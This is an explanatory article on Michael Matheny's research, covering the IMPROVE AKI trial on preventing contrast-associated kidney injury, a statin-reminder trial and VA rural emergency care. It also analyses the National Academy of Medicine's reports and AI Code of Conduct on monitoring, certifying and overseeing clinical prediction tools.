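An accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Jeremiah Brown, an epidemiologist at Dartmouth, led a trial with Matheny called IMPROVE AKI, which tried to get hospitals to act on the risk of kidney injury from cardiac catheterisation. In this procedure, doctors inject a dye that makes the heart's arteries visible on X-ray but can injure the kidneys. Teams can reduce the risk by giving fluids, letting patients drink until two hours beforehand and using less dye. Brown told Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, in *Dartmouth-led study finds that team-based coaching reduces risks of acute kidney injury*, that only about 25% of centres or teams followed the evidence or guidelines.

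Veeva's *IMPROVE AKI Cluster-Randomized Trial* lists a plan for 16 hospitals, and 20 VA hospitals eventually took part. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals, not individual patients, to each kind of help, which suited coaching meant to change how a whole team worked. Half the hospitals received technical assistance from a kidney specialist, and half received coaching in monthly online group meetings. Within each half, some hospitals also got a dashboard that showed their AKI rate over time, adjusted for their patients' risks, and compared it with the rates at other VA hospitals. This two-by-two design gave four combinations of help.

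The active phase ran for 18 months from October 2019. *Team-Based Coaching Intervention to Improve Contrast-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* (Brown, Solomon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 510 of 4,517 patients developed acute kidney injury. The costs below come from *Cost-Effectiveness of Team-Based Coaching With Surveillance for Prevention of Acute Kidney Injuries* (Xiao, Davis and colleagues, 2025).

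| Help the hospital received | AKI cases | AKI rate | Adjusted odds, compared with assistance alone | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 110 | 13.3% | – | $2.69 |
| Assistance and dashboard | 122 | 11.4% | 24% lower | $3.36 |
| Coaching | 190 | 12.7% | 28% lower | $3.97 |
| Coaching and dashboard | 88 | 7.9% | 46% lower | $12.74 |

Hospitals with both coaching and a dashboard clearly did best, but it is less clear that each makes the other more effective. If the two worked independently, their odds ratios of 0.72 and 0.76 would multiply to 0.55, almost exactly the 0.54 that the trial found for the combination. The figure for coaching alone also depends heavily on the adjustment for differences between patients, because the unadjusted rate was barely below the rate for assistance. The trial split 20 hospitals into four groups, so one or two unusual hospitals could affect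 the results a good deal.

Healio's *Some team-based coaching interventions may reduce AKI* (2021) reported that the early effect in patients who already had chronic kidney disease was similar in size but not statistically significant. The trial counted rises in creatinine within 48 hours of the procedure, or seven days for inpatients, according to Trials.co's *IMPROVE AKI Cluster-Randomized Trial* (2018), so it could detect AKI only in patients who had a later blood test.

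The improvement lasted after the coaching stopped. Matheny, Carpenter-Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sustained Improvements After Intervention to Prevent Contrast-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*, followed the same hospitals for another 18 months, to September 2022. The odds of AKI were still 40% lower with coaching and a dashboard than with assistance alone (confidence interval 14% to 58%). By then 13 of the 20 sites had standing orders for fluids and 10 had protocols for limiting dye, which may explain why the improvement lasted.

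Xiao and colleagues estimated that the combination saved $743 per patient over three years compared with assistance alone. Most of this saving depends on the assumed cost of an AKI case. The combination prevented 5.4 cases per 100 patients, which saves $756 per patient at $14,000 a case. Even at $8,200 a case, the lowest cost they tested, the saving would be over $400, far more than the coaching cost. The estimated health gains are less certain because they assumed that patients whose AKI is prevented have the same prognosis as other patients without AKI, but people who develop AKI are often sicker to start with.

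Alerts alone have worked less well. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a University of Pennsylvania trial of almost 2,400 patients in which electronic AKI alerts made no difference to kidney function, dialysis or deaths. In *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, a trial of 200 patients, alerts with recommended steps improved the process of care but not patients' outcomes. In both trials the alerts came after the injury had begun, whereas IMPROVE AKI tried to prevent it.

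### Reminders about statins

Matheny's group has also tested a tool that contacts doctors directly. Guidelines recommend high-intensity statins, the strongest cholesterol-lowering doses, for most people with artery disease, but many do not get them. Salim Virani, a cardiologist then at the Houston VA, led a trial of reminders in 27 primary care clinics in Houston and Nashville. Matheny and Dax Westerman built the system. It searched doctors' notes for past side effects of statins and gave the clinician a summary of the patient's heart disease, earlier prescriptions and side effects, with links to the guidelines.

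The researchers randomly assigned 14 clinics to get the reminders and 13 to continue as usual. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Reminders for clinicians improve prescribing for high cholesterol* (2023), the share of patients on high-intensity statins rose from 53.6% to 55.2% in the reminder clinics and fell from 55.9% to 53.7% in the others. The two changes differ by 3.8 percentage points, and more than half of that comes from the decline in the clinics without reminders.

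DAIC's *Targeted Reminders Increase Prescriptions for High-Intensity Statins* (2023) gives a larger increase, 10.1%, among the 4,532 patients whose doctors received a reminder. Virani described this as one extra patient treated for every 10 reminders. But the system stopped sending reminders to clinicians who had left more than three in a row unsigned, so these patients were more likely to have doctors who were paying attention. The figures also don't match well. A gain of 3.8 points across all 18,427 patients in the reminder clinics is about 700 people, while a gain of 10.1 points among those with reminders is about 460. Either doctors changed their treatment of other patients too, or the two sets of clinics were diverging for other reasons.

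Almost a third of the clinicians eventually opted out. Matheny acknowledged the alert fatigue but called the impact "substantial". Doctors could not prescribe directly from the reminder, and the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial measured prescriptions and refills, so it cannot show whether the reminders prevented heart attacks. A separate Vanderbilt trial, listed in Veeva's *Statin reminders for improving prescribing in primary care*, compares reminders that interrupt the doctor with ones that do not.

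### Rural veterans and the newest kidney project

Matheny and Michael Ward, the emergency physician he mentored, worked together on an electronic tool that monitors prescribing in the VA's emergency departments. The tool was part of the work that led the VA's Office of Rural Health to ask Ward and Anita Vashi, of the Palo Alto VA, to set up an Emergency Medicine Analytics Team. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2024) names Ward and Vashi as the team's directors; Matheny's part was the earlier research. The team is first studying rural veterans' access to urgent treatment, including by telehealth, and the quality of emergency care.

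More than 80% of rural veterans have no access to a VA emergency department or urgent care clinic, Ward said, and the VA spends over $500 million a month on emergency care elsewhere. Those hospitals do not share the VA's integrated record. This weakens the national data as well as the care, because a kidney injury treated at an outside hospital may never appear in the records that Matheny's models use.

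His newest AKI project is with Edward Siew, a kidney specialist who co-authored the 2017 drift paper. Woodruff reports that they have funding to use machine learning in AKI treatment to help patients and clinicians understand the risks and make decisions.

### Do findings from veterans apply to other patients?

The patients in Xiao and colleagues' analysis had a median age of 70, and 97% were men. The analysis included about 3,700 women, but a model that fits men well can make poor predictions for women without much effect on its overall accuracy. A hospital elsewhere would therefore need to check the predictions on its own patients, and separately in women. Using a model at a new hospital is similar to using it at a later date, so the group's methods for choosing an update could help. Matheny told OHDSI it was "critically important" to repeat studies of treatments across US and international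 populations, because doctors in different places treat similar patients differently.

There is also evidence from outside the VA that AKI after heart procedures can be prevented. Matthew James and colleagues tested a different set of measures in Alberta, Canada, introducing them to groups of doctors in stages, according to DocWire News' *Contrast-Associated AKI After Coronary Procedures*. Physician's Weekly reports that with the programme, the AKI rate was 7.2%, compared with 8.6% without it, and doctors used too much dye in 38.1% of procedures, compared with 51.7% without it. The odds of AKI fell by 28%, a smaller effect than coaching and a dashboard had at the VA.

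The savings may be harder to reproduce outside the VA. The VA runs its own hospitals and pays for its patients' later care, so it saves money when a veteran avoids dialysis. If a private hospital paid for the same coaching, much of the saving might go to an insurer.

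## What does he say about governing AI in health care?

Matheny's policy work is largely about who should be responsible for noticing that a prediction model has drifted and deciding what to do about it. He has done most of this work in groups, as lead author or editor, so the positions credited to him are usually shared.

### The 2019 report

Matheny and three colleagues edited *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care: The Hope, the Hype, the Promise, the Peril*, which the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) issued in 2019 and republished in 2022. According to NAM's 2024 summary, the book's main warnings are that AI could lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary care, treat some groups of patients worse than others, and expose private data. It could also displace staff, or make those who remain less attentive because they trust the software too much.

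All of these risks remain, but patients can now use AI without going through a hospital. When the report first appeared, three years before ChatGPT, hospitals and their software suppliers largely decided which AI a patient would encounter. By February 2024, ChatGPT had more than 180 million users, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), and many of them may have been asking it for medical advice. Rules for hospitals won't prevent a chatbot from giving them a wrong diagnosis.

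Many early AI frameworks treated explainability as essential, but the Academy acknowledged in 2024 that large language models make it hard to achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence In Health And Health Care*, published in February 2025, Matheny, Goldsack and colleagues called for research on when explanations are needed, and accepted that a well-tested administrative tool might do without them.

They also wrote that AI had so far had "only limited diffusion and impact" in health care. In a 2023 survey commissioned by Microsoft, more than three-quarters of health care organisations reported using AI, which makes that statement look dated. Both can be true, though, because a hospital may have a tool that makes little difference to its patients.

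### The 2025 article

The February 2025 article appeared in the journal *Health Affairs*, in a series of NAM recommendations for the incoming US administration. Matheny was lead author. Most of his 11 co-authors were academics, including Peter Embí, then chair of Matheny's department. Others worked at Microsoft, Google and Epic, which sells electronic health record systems.

Matheny told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that there was a "tremendous need for measured guidance" on the promise and risks of AI. He hoped the article would promote discussion. The article's specific proposals come from all 12 authors.

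They argue that a hospital should test a tool on its own patients before using it, under conditions close to those of daily care, and keep checking it afterward. They call this continued checking algorithmovigilance, a term Embí had used in a 2021 paper on monitoring algorithms for effectiveness and fairness. It resembles pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs already in use, and Matheny had taken the same approach with devices. He, Embí and Sharon Davis published a paper on maintaining prediction tools in 2024.

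### A sepsis tool and a risk calculator

The article supports this argument with two failures. One involved a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment with antibiotics. Epic, a records vendor that the article does not name, had distributed the tool nationally. At one hospital, the tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

The article also reports that the tool detected 183 patients, or 7%, who had not received antibiotics in time. Its wording is ambiguous, but the numbers are consistent if the tool detected 843 patients in all and doctors had already treated the other 660 promptly. If so, the tool could have sped up treatment for only about one patient in 14.

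This is strong evidence for local testing, because a trial run on the hospital's past records could have exposed the problem before any doctor relied on the tool. It is weaker evidence for continuous monitoring, because nothing in the example shows that performance had declined over time. The figures also don't show how many patients were harmed. Matheny and his co-authors acknowledge that research on AI's effects on patient safety is very limited.

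The other failure was a commercial risk calculator that a large academic medical centre used to decide which patients should get extra help. It scored patients by their past use of health care instead of how ill they were. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one has had trouble getting appointments and so has cost the health system less. That person would get a lower score and a smaller chance of help, so earlier unequal treatment would lead to more of it.

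Calibration checks alone might not catch this, because a model whose spending predictions prove correct is well calibrated even though it is a poor guide to who needs care. The example shows that someone must ask whether a model predicts the right outcome, and compare its scores with a separate measure of illness in each group of patients.

### Fixed rules and oversight that adapts

Matheny and colleagues distinguish "hard/fixed" governance, meaning legislation and regulation, from "soft/fluid" governance, meaning certification and best practice. They see a need for both but want oversight to prioritize learning over static rules.

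Calibration drift helps to explain why. Suppose a regulator approves one version of a kidney-risk model and requires a full new application for any change. Three years later the model overestimates the risk, and the rule meant to protect patients delays the repair. For AI that counts as a medical device, the FDA has a partial solution called a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes its intended updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan. The developer can then make those updates without a new application for each one.

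Flexible oversight could become weak oversight. The article's proposal is meant to prevent this by keeping some controls fixed, such as reporting standards and ethical guidelines, while regulators revisit approvals for particular uses as evidence accumulates. It does not specify who would order a hospital to stop using a failing tool.

For the many tools outside the FDA's authority, the authors want certification that becomes more demanding over time, so that doctors can trust a product without being AI experts. They compare this with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which set standards for laboratory testing. Those amendments are federal law, and a US laboratory generally needs a certificate under them to test patients' samples, so the comparison supports compulsory certification more strongly than voluntary certification.

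### Can a small hospital afford this?

Monitoring takes staff, computing and good data, and large academic centres can pay for these more easily than community hospitals. To address this, the article proposes federal incentives, wider reimbursement by Medicare and Medicaid, and cheaper, simpler methods. Some of the authors and others have also proposed assurance laboratories, which would evaluate tools across several centres.

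Even with more money, a small hospital would still have too few cases to measure its tool's performance precisely. The hospital in the sepsis example had 2,552 cases, enough to estimate the tool's detection rate at between about 31% and 35%. With only 50 cases, the same result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 20% to 46%. A small hospital could need years to collect enough cases to tell whether its tool was poor or mediocre.

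Pooling data and certification would both help, but a certificate cannot fully replace a local test. The sepsis tool was already in national use when one hospital discovered how badly it performed there. Realistically, outside laboratories could do most of the measurement while each hospital looked for large failures and problems with its own data. This suggestion goes a little further than the article, which recommends both local validation and certification but doesn't settle how much of one could replace the other.

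### Training, research and liability

The article recommends that all health care staff learn the basics of AI. But clinicians are already burning out, so the authors also want schools to identify skills that AI is making redundant and stop adding requirements without removing any. They think it unreasonable to expect every doctor to earn the equivalent of a second degree in computing, and want hospitals to treat data scientists, engineers and security experts as essential staff instead.

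They ask for research funding to study disease, medical practice and the delivery of care. One of their questions is how to use AI for early detection when doctors have little or no capacity to act on the result. Matheny's own trials raised a similar problem, because accurate warnings did not always change treatment.

Liability is a harder problem. If an AI recommendation injures a patient, the patient might sue the developer, the hospital or the doctor, but may lack the evidence to show where the error began. Doctors have traditionally carried much of the responsibility, but they may be unable to evaluate the software or find out how its developer trained it. The article warns that this uncertainty may discourage hospitals, especially those with few resources, from using helpful tools.

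The authors ask professional and national bodies to explain the most common legal questions, write model licence terms that divide responsibility clearly, and draft standard terms for insurance or compensation between the parties. These measures would help a hospital negotiate with a vendor, but they would do less for an injured patient, who is not a party to the contract. A small hospital may also have too little bargaining power to get a large vendor to accept the terms.

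### From draft to AI Code of Conduct

The NAM had meanwhile begun a broader project. In 2023 it convened leaders from health care, technology, research and bioethics to produce an AI Code of Conduct, with Embí on the 21-member steering committee. Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the Academy, was lead author of the draft published in April 2024. Matheny edited the final version, published in May 2025, with Adams, Elaine Fontaine and Sunita Krishnan. He was the only editor from outside the Academy.

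For the draft, the team compared 60 documents on responsible AI. Fairness and transparency appeared widely, but the documents less consistently covered involving the people affected, checking safety after launch, and limiting the use of energy and other resources.

Under the Code's ten principles, AI in health care should be engaged (guided by people's needs and preferences), safe, effective, equitable, efficient, accessible, transparent, accountable, secure and adaptive. Six commitments turn these principles into aims for action. For each commitment, the table gives a priority from the National Academy of Medicine and lists who the Academy expects to act.

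| Commitment | Aim | One priority | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance humanity | Put human health and connection first | Independent certification, with public results | Federal agencies |
| Ensure equity | Distribute benefits and risks fairly | Support for organisations with few resources | Federal agencies |
| Engage impacted individuals | Treat people as partners throughout | Local governance bodies | Developers, health systems, insurers, patients, governments and others |
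| Improve workforce well-being | Renew staff morale and shared purpose | Retraining | Schools, professional societies, researchers, federal agencies |
| Monitor performance | Track and share effects on health and safety | Standard safety and quality measures | Federal agencies, researchers, accreditation and patient safety bodies |
| Innovate and learn | Keep improving practice | A national research agenda | Federal agencies and researchers |

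The ten principles kept their names from the draft, and the commitments changed little. The sixth commitment gained the phrase "with scalable design", and its aim changed from advancing "clinical practice", the wording in slides AMIA published in 2024, to advancing "practice". The added phrase matters to small hospitals because, according to the Code's chapter on putting the commitments into practice, tools that are expensive to run will stay in large, well-funded systems.

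The bigger change was the added detail on what each group should do, which the draft had left to later working groups. Most people who commented on the draft found it clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was enough to focus attention and action. The National Academy of Medicine replied that it had expected this, since the draft was a starting point.

*Toward an artificial intelligence code of conduct for health* (2025) made the case for the project in an informatics journal before the final Code appeared. The article, whose authors include Deven McGraw, Suchi Saria and Adams, calls for a unified framework covering the design, use and evaluation of AI for both individual patients and whole populations.

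### A hospital buys a prediction tool

If a hospital wants software to predict acute kidney injury, the developer should, under "Monitor performance", disclose where and when it collected the training data and which kinds of patients the data describe. A hospital that treats mostly women would have good reason to hesitate over a tool built on VA records, because most VA patients are men. Matheny and his co-authors recommend local testing, which the hospital could do by running the tool on its own past admissions.

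After launch, clinicians, managers, statisticians and technical staff would compare predictions with outcomes and check that the incoming data were still complete. They would also look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. One suggested remedy is an "AI timeout", in which someone must explicitly review the output. The hospital would report both harm and success to the developer and users, then adjust or withdraw the tool if necessary. The developer should make this easier by supplying monitoring software and a way to report problems.

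The hospital would still have to decide how many missed cases were too many. The Code is deliberately general, and its authors want others to develop standard safety measures, among other things. They also suggest that the VA's health service openly share the data, algorithms and performance results of the AI it uses. That would give smaller hospitals results to compare with their own.

### What happens if a hospital ignores the Code?

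Nothing in the Code would penalise that hospital, which is the most serious weakness of a voluntary framework. The Academy says it does not expect wholesale adoption and intends the Code as a "touchstone" for organisations writing their own policies. It reasons from the theory of complex adaptive systems that a few simple rules can change a whole system if they are widely followed. In the draft, Adams and her colleagues wanted rules that were "widely acceptable and broadly incontrovertible", but such rules are also easy to endorse without changing anything.

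The stronger reply is that others could enforce the commitments. The National Academy of Medicine says the FDA could add them to its criteria for approving products, research funders could include them in calls for proposals, and Medicare could make them a condition of participation. Those steps could make compliance worth a hospital's money, but each would require a decision by a federal agency.

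Some binding rules already existed when the Code appeared in 2025. The FDA regulated AI that qualified as a medical device. The health department's technology office required transparency and risk management for AI decision support in certified record systems. Civil rights rules prohibited discrimination through tools that guide patient care. Medicare required its private insurance plans to base coverage decisions on a patient's individual circumstances rather than on a general algorithm.

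These rules leave gaps between agencies, and federal policy can change quickly. Matheny and his co-authors discussed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which did not mention liability. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, two days before their article appeared online.

### The role of technology companies

Companies that sell health technology helped write both documents. Bakul Patel of Google and Roy Jakobs of Philips were two of the three leaders of the Code's author group. The group had 21 members, including two people from Microsoft and one from UnitedHealth Group. Such companies have an interest in flexible rules, and their representatives helped define responsible behaviour for their own products.

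The National Academy of Medicine required authors, editors and contributors to disclose relevant interests, which lets readers judge conflicts of interest but does not remove them. It also sent the draft to outside reviewers. According to the Academy, three foundations and the National Institutes of Health funded the work, and no technology company did. Under the Code, developers should recognise conflicts between profit and the commitments, and put the commitments first "while still meeting business needs", a phrase that leaves them a good deal of discretion.

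Companies are involved because they know how their systems work and because a code they reject would be hard to apply. The *Health Affairs* article, which had an Epic employee among its authors, also reported the sepsis failure, although it did not name the company. The adaptable oversight it favors suits the industry, but it also follows from Matheny's research on models that need repeated correction. In the webinar slides *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of AI and ML in Healthcare*, Matheny declared that he had no conflicts of interest.

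### Generative AI and human judgement

On 20 August 2026, Vanderbilt University published a profile of Matheny, *Michael Matheny: AI to improve human-centered healthcare for patients, practitioners*. The university's summary describes him as "passionate about combining AI technologies with a human touch" and mentions his work to protect patients with implanted devices.

The Code says more precisely that AI should support human decisions until there is adequate evidence, for each use, that it performs at least as well as people and can do so safely and fairly over time. The rule therefore allows AI more independence as it improves. The Code compares the arrangement to a copilot in aviation, but warns that people can rely too heavily on AI recommendations. Human review provides little protection if a doctor approves every suggestion.

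The editors and authors distinguish generative AI from the older models that Matheny has mostly studied. They consider generative tools especially promising for summarising notes and drafting reports, but they consider prediction models better established for high-stakes medical decisions. Generative tools can take on new tasks without retraining, but they can also invent information.

Both traits make monitoring harder. Staff can compare a kidney-risk estimate with a blood test two days later, but a summary of a patient's notes has no single correct version, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the notes and judge which omissions matter. If doctors start using the same tool to suggest treatments, the hospital has to find out and then run a new test.
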